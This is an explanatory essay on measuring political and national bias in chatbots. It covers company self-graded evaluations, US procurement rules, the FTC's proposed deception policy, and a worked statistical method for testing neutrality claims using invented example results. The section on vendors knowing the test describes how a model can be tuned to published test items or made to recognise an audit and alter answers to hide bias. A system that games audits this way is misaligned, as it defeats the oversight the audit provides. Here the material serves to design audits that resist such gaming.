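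The models were tested under different conditions. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic had recently added instructions on even-handedness to Claude's prompt. It acknowledges that a system prompt can noticeably affect the result, so GPT-5's 89% may not reflect ChatGPT's behavior. However, Gemini scored highest despite having none, so the lack of a system prompt doesn't guarantee a low score.

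Even-handedness is also not accuracy. A model could give both sides equally detailed, confident and false arguments and pass.

### When a company grades itself

Both companies used a judge that was also one of the models under test. Anthropic's results show no obvious sign of favoritism, since two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample of the responses, and the two judges agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time.

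Much of the judges' agreement could be due to chance, because most pairs passed. The six models' scores average 89.5%, and two judges who each passed 89.5% of pairs at random would agree about 81% of the time (0.895² + 0.105²). According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the judges differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama's low score therefore depends more on the choice of judge than the other models' scores do.

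OpenAI's post doesn't report how often its judge agreed with people or with another company's model. It gives only a simplified version of the judge's instructions, while Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions for others to use.

The main problem is that the company chooses the standard, and a judge from another company would not solve it. OpenAI based its scoring on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and trains its models to follow the same document. A refusal counts as bias only if the Model Spec doesn't justify it. If a company's rules treated two governments differently, a test based on those rules could miss it.

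Another option is to let users judge bias. The political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. A small change to the prompt made many of the models seem more neutral. This approach relies on users' perceptions instead of a company's definition of bias, but people can perceive an accurate answer as slanted when they dislike it.

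For national bias, the largest gap is in what the tests cover. Anthropic assessed only American politics. OpenAI began with American English and left out web search. It reports early signs that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions, and concludes that its framework works globally. But the amount of bias could still differ between regions.

Good results on American politics may not carry over to other countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of requests in Anthropic's test, while the Oversight Board reported a 59% refusal rate for requests to criticize authorities in restrictive jurisdictions. These results don't contradict each other, because the Board used different requests and sent them through the API. But a buyer who saw only Anthropic's result would not expect a rate as high as the Board's.

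### Neutrality in federal contracts

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. *Truth-seeking* requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Fortune (2025) placed Anthropic's test in the context of the administration's campaign against "woke AI".

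The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo to agencies, requires every new contract for a language model to include these principles as terms. An agency must ask the vendor for at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

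Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance in May. Agencies are encouraged but not required to follow the memo for national security systems. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The memo sets no pass mark and requires no independent test. An agency that wants more evidence can ask for the vendor's own bias evaluations, such as tests with paired political prompts. A company could therefore support a sale with an evaluation that it ran itself and graded with its own model.

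Two of the optional questions an agency can ask bear directly on national bias: which training or development took place outside the United States, and whether the vendor changed the model to comply with rules from any government other than the federal one. The second question, as worded, would reveal changes made to comply with Colorado's rules as well as those made to satisfy Chinese censors. Neither question would reveal whether the model defaults to American perspectives, and the neutrality principle wouldn't cover such a default if it were unintentional.

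The order's choice of which ideas to call ideological is not neutral. Its list includes critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism, according to *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The three advocacy groups accept that the order may be lawful for models the government buys, because the government can generally choose what speech to adopt as its own, but they object to extending its approach to everyone else's models.

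### Hidden steering as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed such an extension on July 1, 2026. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision.

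*FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains the FTC's reasoning. AI companies have told consumers, explicitly or by implication, that their systems try to do what the user asks as accurately as possible, so consumers expect truthful answers. A company that secretly trains its model to pursue an ideological goal may therefore be deceiving them. Ordinary errors don't count as deception, because the FTC is concerned with deliberate design. A company can avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but a sentence buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

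Under the proposal, compliance with a state law would not be a defense. The FTC also argues that federal law overrides state laws that require such deception, and uses Colorado's AI law as its main example.

In a comment on the website of the policy group TechFreedom, Sayyed agrees with several parts of this argument: AI products are not exempt from Section 5, a company's motive is irrelevant if it misleads people, fine print can't correct a misleading impression, and users have an interest in knowing if a model pursues a goal they wouldn't expect.

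The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank, asks the FTC to go further and require a notice when an answer relies heavily on media controlled by an adversarial government (*Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy*, 2026). FDD cites the study by Waight and colleagues as evidence that when a government controls the press, models' answers are more favorable to it. But that study mainly found a difference between languages, so it is weaker evidence about the answers Americans get when they write in English. A notice would be practical when a chatbot searches the web and there is a record of the pages it used, but much harder to provide for a slant that a model absorbed from millions of training documents.

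### Slogans, evidence and the First Amendment

Sayyed's main objection is that the FTC treats slogans as factual promises. Deception law usually ignores *puffery*, meaning exaggerated claims that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, and nobody can test whether a chatbot is like an expert in your pocket. If the FTC believes that consumers take such a slogan as a promise of undistorted answers, it needs surveys or similar evidence. The FTC cites a figure that users accept more than 90% of AI answers without checking them, but as Sayyed points out, this shows that people rely on the answers, not what they believe about the model's training.

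This objection is convincing for taglines but not for specific claims like OpenAI's 0.01% figure or Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5. The FTC can already demand evidence for those claims without a new policy.

Sayyed also criticizes the FTC for applying its principle selectively. The FTC's examples of hidden aims include "equity" and correcting "historical injustices", but it exempts some safety refusals and cybersecurity limits that also keep users from getting what they asked for. The agency's main evidence that companies train models to distort facts is one news story about an employee's remarks.

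Other critics deny that there is an undistorted model to compare with. The law firm ZwillGen argues in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) that accuracy is itself a result of steering, since a model that has only been pre-trained just continues text. ZwillGen asked three chatbots for the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. ChatGPT chose Franklin Roosevelt, Albert Einstein and Martin Luther King. Claude and Gemini both chose Henry Ford instead of Einstein. None of these answers is wrong, so a regulator couldn't identify the "best" one. The argument doesn't extend to questions with a clear correct answer, such as what Spain's emergency number is.

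The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the FTC's assumption that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. ZwillGen gives the example of early facial recognition systems, which worked well for white men and worse for others until developers improved the training data. Whether reducing bias helps accuracy depends on the standard used to measure bias. Correcting a model's errors about African countries makes it more accurate, but training it to name Chad as the safer country as often as Denmark would make it less accurate.

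The constitutional objection is that a developer's choices about a model's answers are speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media platforms' choices about which posts to show as protected expression. Public Knowledge and the other two groups compare the policy to a federal agency deciding that a newspaper had put ideology before accuracy, then ordering it to change its editing or print a prominent warning. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also objects to the FTC judging what is true.

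The FTC would probably reply that it is policing misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. This is a good answer if a company has made a specific false claim about its product, but a much weaker one if the supposed promise is implied and the FTC has to judge the politics of the model's answers to decide whether the company broke it. *Moody* also did not settle how far the First Amendment protects the design of AI models, as Sayyed acknowledges.

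The American Civil Liberties Union (2026) separates a model's speech from its use in decisions. A developer's choice about how a chatbot discusses immigration is editorial. Rejecting a job applicant because of national origin is conduct, and the law can forbid it whether a person or a program scores the applicant. This distinction addresses part of the FTC's complaint about Colorado, whose law mainly concerns such decisions. Sayyed adds that a company could obey a state law and still avoid deception by telling users how the law affects its model.

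The Federal Trade Commission (2026) voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, with a deadline of July 31. The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and there is no known report of its adoption since. Even if adopted, it would have limited force, because policy statements are the FTC's least binding tool, according to the law firm BCLP.

### Can any model be neutral?

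No model can be neutral by every standard, because the standards conflict, for example on whether Denmark is safer than Chad. Choosing raters from many backgrounds wouldn't remove the conflict, since someone still has to decide what to do when the raters disagree. Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition and notes that the more dimensions a test includes, the less likely any model is to pass.

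The impossibility of perfect neutrality doesn't excuse every difference in how a model treats countries. Two models in the Oversight Board's test wrote every critical flyer and limerick, so a vendor can't use that excuse if its model refuses to write them about some leaders but not others.

ZwillGen suggests judging companies by whether they can support their claims. A vendor could replace "unbiased" with a promise narrow enough for one well-designed test to prove false. For example, it could name a model version, ten languages and 40 countries, and promise that the model's refusal rates for requests in those languages to criticize those countries' heads of government will differ by no more than five percentage points.

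Some questions can't be answered without assuming a country, and for these a vendor could promise that the model will name the country it assumes. When asked about a disputed border, the model could attribute each claim to the government that makes it. It is easier to check whether a model does these things than whether it is objective.

The vendor would also have to list its exceptions, including any that a government requires. To make an honest promise about flyers, a Chinese developer would have to exclude the targets that China's content rules protect. Customers would then know about the restriction before buying the model, even if the developer could not remove it.

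## How to test a claim of neutrality

Suppose a company advertises that its model "treats requests about all governments alike". An outside tester can check this claim without the company's help, but must first restate it as something that test results could contradict. The company, claim and test results in this section are invented.

### A statement that can fail

The tester has to define "alike". It could mean equal refusal rates, equally harsh criticism or equally accurate answers. In this example, the tester chooses equal treatment and measures it by refusal rate, because people can usually agree on whether a model did what the user asked.

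The claim to test is then that, in version 4.1 of the model, the refusal rate for requests to criticize a leader differs by less than five percentage points between countries that Freedom House rates "free" and those it rates "not free".

Broad claims about a model's politics have often proved unreliable, which is a reason to prefer narrower ones. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 propositions, four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that used the test on language models, ten used prompts meant to force a choice. Without such prompts, three of the four GPT models they tested never chose an option. Small changes of wording made GPT-3.5 contradict itself on 23 propositions. It also mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the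 multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, such as a blog post.

Those models are long out of date, and newer ones may be more stable. But Khan and colleagues found similar instability a year later, so the advice that Röttger and colleagues drew from their results still applies. They recommended testing models on what users are likely to ask them to do, varying the wording, and limiting claims to the setting tested.

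The five points are the *margin*, the largest difference that still counts as neutral. The tester has to set it in advance, because a tester who chooses it after seeing the results can make almost any model pass or fail. The Oversight Board found a gap of 20 points for flyers and limericks, so a margin of five would allow a gap a quarter of that size. The gaps that mattered in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) were 30 to 48 points. That study also used a margin of five points, and repeated the analysis with margins of three and seven.

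*Relative Bias* (2025) instead derives the margin from how much other models differ from one another. That works for comparing vendors, but it is a poor test of neutrality because a bias shared by every vendor would count as normal.

### Countries, requests and translations

The tester draws 20 countries at random from each of Freedom House's two lists. This prevents the tester from picking countries already known for high refusal rates, and gives the tester an answer if a vendor suspects such picking.

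Next, the tester writes 1,100 requests and uses each one twice, once for a "free" country and once for a "not free" one, changing only the country and the leader's name. Each country gets 55 requests. A request might be for a short speech criticizing the leader over bus fares, to be read at a rally in Toronto. Every rally is in Toronto because a model might otherwise refuse out of concern for a user in Bangkok. The Board's flyer prompts had this weakness. The complaints also have to be plausible anywhere. If a speech accuses a leader of rigging an election, the charge will be true in some countries and false in others, and a model has good reason to refuse the false one.

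The test runs in English and in four other languages chosen at random from those the vendor supports. Native speakers check that every translation matches the original in strength as well as meaning. If "criticize" becomes "insult" in one language, a higher refusal rate there may reflect the translation.

A model can also treat governments unequally without refusing anything. To test for this, the tester also asks which of two governments handled the same invented incident better and includes "both equally well" as an option. Half of these questions name one country first and half name the other first, and the options appear in random order.

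The tester should also send the requests in random order. If all the requests about "free" countries went out on Monday and the rest on Friday, a model update on Wednesday could look like political bias. The tester sends each request three times and averages the results. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers. In one of Miller's examples, a temperature of zero triples the part of the variance that repetition can't reduce.

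### Testing the product as well as the model

A claim of neutrality is addressed to people who use the chatbot, so the tester has to send the requests through the chat window as well as the API. In October 2025, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT both ways (*Dual Standards*, 2026). Their GPT-4o judge classified 18% of each chatbot's web answers as moderated, compared with 9% of Gemini's API answers and 13% of ChatGPT's. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found more social sycophancy in the chat product for three of four models. But DeepSeek's rate of moral sycophancy, a form of siding with the user, was lower in the chat window (43.0%) than through the API (82.3%).

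The choice between testing through the API and testing in the chat window can change which model looks less biased. Wang and colleagues found that, on a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% against 91.5%) but lower in the chat window (90.8% against 93.9%).

Their controls make a good template. They created new accounts, turned off memory and chat history, opened a fresh browser and a new chat for every question, and submitted each question to the API and the chat window within seconds of each other. They asked at most 150 questions every three hours. At that pace, sending 2,200 requests in each of five languages would take about nine days, or four weeks with the repeats. Companies' terms of service may forbid automated use of the chat window. Lipphardt and colleagues had to enter their prompts by hand after automated attempts failed.

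The tester records the exact model name, date, account type, settings and location for every answer. Location can affect the answers. *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models at 12 locations and found that moderation varied substantially with geography.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show neutrality

A standard significance test assumes there is no difference and measures the evidence against that assumption. If the evidence is weak, the assumption is not rejected, so a vendor could pass by using a very small sample.

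An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the difference is at least as large as the margin. The model passes only if the data rule that out. The usual version has two one-sided tests. One must rule out a gap of five points or more against "not free" countries, and the other must rule out a gap of that size against "free" ones. If each test has a 5% error rate, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5. A model whose true gap is exactly five points then passes at most 5% of the time.

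The table shows three possible results for the invented model.

| Requests per group | Refused, "free" | Refused, "not free" | 90% interval for the gap | Significance test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16% | 24% | −5 to 21 points | No significant difference | Fails |
| 1,100 | 19% | 21% | −0.8 to 4.8 points | No significant difference | Passes |
| 20,000 | 19.5% | 20.5% | 0.3 to 1.7 points | Significant difference | Passes |

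A vendor that tests 50 requests per group could truthfully report no significant difference, even though the true gap could be as large as the one the Board found. With 20,000 requests per group, the test detects a real gap, but it is too small to matter by the standard set in advance.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends equivalence tests for regulatory audits because they require the firm to demonstrate compliance. Failing one doesn't prove bias, however, because even a perfectly neutral model would fail with 50 requests per group. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin that the data would support, rather than only a pass or fail. That margin is about 4.8 points for the test with 1,100 requests, so a reader who sets the limit at three points can see that the model has not met it.

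### How many requests the test needs

The number of independent requests needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the expected refusal rate and *d* is the margin. The value of *z*₁ depends on the error rate, and is 1.645 for 5%. The value of *z*₂ depends on the *power*, the chance that a truly neutral model passes. For 80% power it is 1.282, because a neutral model can fail in either direction and each direction gets half of the remaining 20%. With a refusal rate of 20% and a margin of five points,

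*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.32 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,097

or about 1,100 requests per group. Halving the margin would quadruple the number.

This calculation assumes that the true gap is zero. If the true gap is two points, the model should still pass, but the test has to distinguish two points from five instead of zero from five. That takes about 2,200 requests per group.

Pairing the requests can reduce the number needed. A request for a gentle limerick is easier to grant than one for a furious speech, whichever country it concerns, and comparing the two versions of each request removes that source of variation. If the results within pairs have a correlation of 0.5, Miller's formula halves the variance, so about 550 pairs would be enough. (The paper's own example with this correlation gives a reduction of one third, which doesn't match the formula.) The tester can't know the correlation beforehand,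 so 1,100 pairs is a safer plan.

### Repeating a request is not new evidence

A model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again, so ten refusals to write the same limerick mostly show that the model refuses that limerick. Sending 110 requests ten times each therefore gives less evidence about how the model treats a group than sending 1,100 different requests, although both produce 1,100 answers per group.

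Correlated answers count for less, just as correlated models do. The *design effect* measures by how much:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

where *m* is the number of answers per request and *r* is the correlation among them. If *r* is 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, and the 1,100 answers are worth only 1,100 / 8.2, or about 134 independent ones. A tester who ignored this would report a 90% interval of about 2.8 points on either side of the estimate. The correct figure is about 8 points, so the model could not pass a five-point test whatever it did.

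Standard errors that allow for this are called *clustered*. Miller compared them with ordinary ones on tests of Anthropic's models. The clustered standard error was three times as large as the ordinary one on a reading test with many questions about each passage, and 1.9 times as large on a set of 250 math problems, each in ten languages. Translations of one request are therefore not independent evidence either. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) does these calculations.

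Repeating a request is still useful because it shows how consistent the model is and makes the result for that request more precise. The tester has to average the repeated results and count them as one request.

Answers about the same country also resemble one another. If their correlation is only 0.05, then with 55 requests for each of 20 countries, the design effect is 1 + 54 × 0.05 = 3.7, and the 1,100 requests provide as much information as about 297 independent ones. Adding requests about the same 20 countries can't raise that number above 20 / 0.05 = 400.

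Whether variation between countries adds sampling error depends on the vendor's claim. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 article from the US standards agency that includes CAISI, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The same distinction applies to countries. If the vendor claims neutrality only among the 40 countries tested, the variation adds no sampling error. If the vendor claims neutrality toward all governments, the tester should include every country on both lists and send fewer requests about each.

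### When an average hides a failure

Suppose the tester runs the full test in all five languages and gets these results.

| Language | Refused, "free" | Refused, "not free" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19% | 21% | +2 |
| Spanish | 21% | 20% | −1 |
| French | 20% | 18% | −2 |
| Arabic | 22% | 21% | −1 |
| Vietnamese | 18% | 28% | +10 |
| Average | 20.0% | 21.6% | +1.6 |

The average gap is 1.6 points, and the model would pass even if clustering doubled the standard error. But the gap for Vietnamese speakers is ten points, twice the five-point margin.

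The English result also hides a failure. Of the 231 refusals for "not free" countries, 39 concern one country, for which the model refused 71% of 55 requests. It refused 18% of requests for the other 19 countries, slightly below the rate for the "free" ones. A vendor could therefore pass a test of averages, and advertise the result, with a model that protects one government and treats the other 39 alike.

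The tester therefore has to check each country in each language, but running so many checks can make a neutral model look biased. With 40 countries and five languages, there are 200 results. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a perfectly neutral model will produce about ten false alarms.

The strictest common remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% threshold by the number of checks, *m*. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which Wang and colleagues used for their 63 comparisons, is less strict. The tester sorts the *p*-values (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference) from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 5% × 1/*m*, the next with 5% × 2/*m*, and so on. The largest *p*-value that falls below its limit counts as a finding, and so do all the smaller ones.

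For example, five checks might give *p*-values of 0.003, 0.015, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.60. Without correction, four of them are below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction lowers the limit to 0.01, which leaves one. The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the *p*-values, from smallest to largest, with limits of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, which leaves three. Under standard assumptions, no more than about 5% of the findings this method keeps are false alarms in the long run. The result for the country with 71% refusals would easily remain significant under either correction.

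To prove neutrality in all five languages, a vendor's model has to pass a test in each. This requirement doesn't make a biased model more likely to pass, so the tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, but it does make a neutral model more likely to fail. With 80% power in each language and independent results, a neutral model would pass all five tests only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Raising this to 90% would take about 2,000 requests per group in each language. Proving neutrality separately for each of the 40 countries would take far more, because 55 requests about one country leave its refusal rate uncertain by about nine percentage points either way.

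### Checking the judge

If an LLM judge classifies the answers, the tester needs two facts about it. *Sensitivity* is the share of real refusals that the judge labels as refusals, and *specificity* is the share of other answers that it labels correctly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use them to correct the judge's result:

true rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

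Suppose the refusal rate measured with the judge is 20% in both English and Vietnamese. The judge's specificity is 97% in both languages, but its sensitivity is 95% in English and only 70% in Vietnamese, where it misclassifies polite evasions as answers. The corrected refusal rates are 0.17 / 0.92 = 18.5% in English and 0.17 / 0.67 = 25.4% in Vietnamese, a gap of almost seven points that is absent from the uncorrected rates.

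Overall accuracy would not have shown this, so people have to check the judge separately in each language and for each group of countries. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow norms of research integrity, had three people label 200 answers for each of five ways of framing a request. The judges agreed with the majority label about 91% of the time overall, but less often when the request was covert.

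Raw agreement can also overstate a judge's reliability. When Lipphardt and colleagues asked whether Gemini's API and web answers were similar, GPT-4o agreed with the human verdict 80% of the time, but chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far agreement rises above chance, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. It was only 0.30 between GPT-4o and the human verdict, but 0.85 between GPT-4o and a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. A tester who relied on the two models to check each other would have greatly overestimated GPT-4o's agreement with the human verdict.

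The human checks also add uncertainty. For the judge with 95% sensitivity and 97% specificity, if people label 400 answers for each group of countries, half of them refusals, uncertainty about the judge's accuracy adds a standard error of about 1.6 points to the gap. That is nearly as much as the 1.7 points from the 1,100 requests. People also make mistakes, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that these carry over into any estimate of the judge's accuracy. Two native speakers should therefore label each answer independently.

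Using several judges also helps. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analyzed a safety test in which the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and the wording of the judges' instructions for less than 0.5%. Adding test items does not reduce the error from relying on one judge. Using three judges, each with three wordings of the instructions, cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

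The tester can first try the whole procedure on cases with a known answer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) builds on a method that compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise, and also includes cases with a known effect. The tester could split the "free" countries' requests at random into two halves, which should show no gap beyond chance, and then instruct the model to refuse everything about two of the 20 "not free" countries. That would raise the group's refusal rate by about eight points, and if the model still passed, the test would be useless.

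### When the vendor knows the test

If the tester publishes the 1,100 requests, the vendor can train the model to grant them. This need not be fraud, since the vendor may just be fixing the failures the test found. But the model may then grant requests like the published ones, such as speeches about bus fares, and still refuse others that weren't in the test, such as petitions about hospitals.

A dishonest vendor could hide more bias by recognizing the test and changing its answers only there. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) calculates that a vendor can hide a one-percentage-point gap in a balanced test of 400 questions by altering only two answers. By the same arithmetic, the invented vendor could shrink an eight-point gap to two points by altering 66 of its 2,200 answers.

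One defense against false answers is to include questions whose answers the tester already knows from another source. If 3% of the model's answers are false, and the tester places 100 such questions at random and can recognize any false answer to them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. The chance would be lower in practice, because a model may refuse a request one day and grant it the next without any deception.

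The tester should also avoid special access arranged by the vendor. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) shows that an audit through a single channel run by the company can establish only that the channel complies, not that the product does. Vendors have more difficulty singling out test accounts that are ordinary accounts, opened under different names and also used for everyday questions.

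The most practical protection is to publish the method and keep the requests secret. NIST (2026) has started a program that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, although its first tasks concern images. The requests in a chatbot test can't stay secret for long, because the vendor receives each one when the tester sends it. The tester therefore needs a new set for each round, written by the same rules. If the model passes on last year's requests and fails on the new ones, the vendor has probably tuned it to the old test. The tester can publish a digital fingerprint of the file of requests before the test and release the file afterwards, to show that nobody swapped the requests after seeing the results.

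Retesting is necessary even with an honest vendor, because a result applies only to one model on the dates it was tested. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) offers an example of how to do this. Its public website charts how often several systems flag content over time and links each result to its date and the exact text used.

### What outsiders cannot see

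All of this is *black-box* testing, in which the tester sees only what goes in and what comes out. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this is the minimum an informative audit requires, since it gives direct evidence about the system. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but that is too strong, given the differences between APIs and chatbots.

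A fixed version number doesn't guarantee that a model stays the same. Many companies sell access to fixed versions, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that third parties rarely check them for changes. Some APIs reveal the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens, and the paper's method uses them to detect changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. A tester could run this check at the start and end of each round of testing. It would show whether the model had changed, but not whether the change affected how it treats governments. The check also doesn't work through a chat window, which doesn't display these probabilities.

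A tester who finds the gap in Vietnamese can't tell whether it comes from the training text, the raters, the system prompt or a separate filter. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) describes two further kinds of access. *White-box* access lets an auditor examine and fine-tune the model. *Outside-the-box* access covers training data, documentation, deployment details and the company's own test results. An auditor who had the system prompt and the filters could remove them one at a time and see whether the gap disappeared.

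Current American rules provide little of what is needed to test a claim of neutrality. In its memo on unbiased AI, the Office of Management and Budget tells agencies not to require sensitive technical data such as model weights, according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025).

Much of what a tester needs is less sensitive than model weights. A company could publish its system prompts, as Anthropic does for its apps, announce every change to a named version, and let researchers automate tests of the chat window. It could also show an auditor, in confidence, the instructions it gives raters. Outside testing is enough to show that the invented claim is false in Vietnamese and for one government, but only the company's records could show whether anyone intended the bias.
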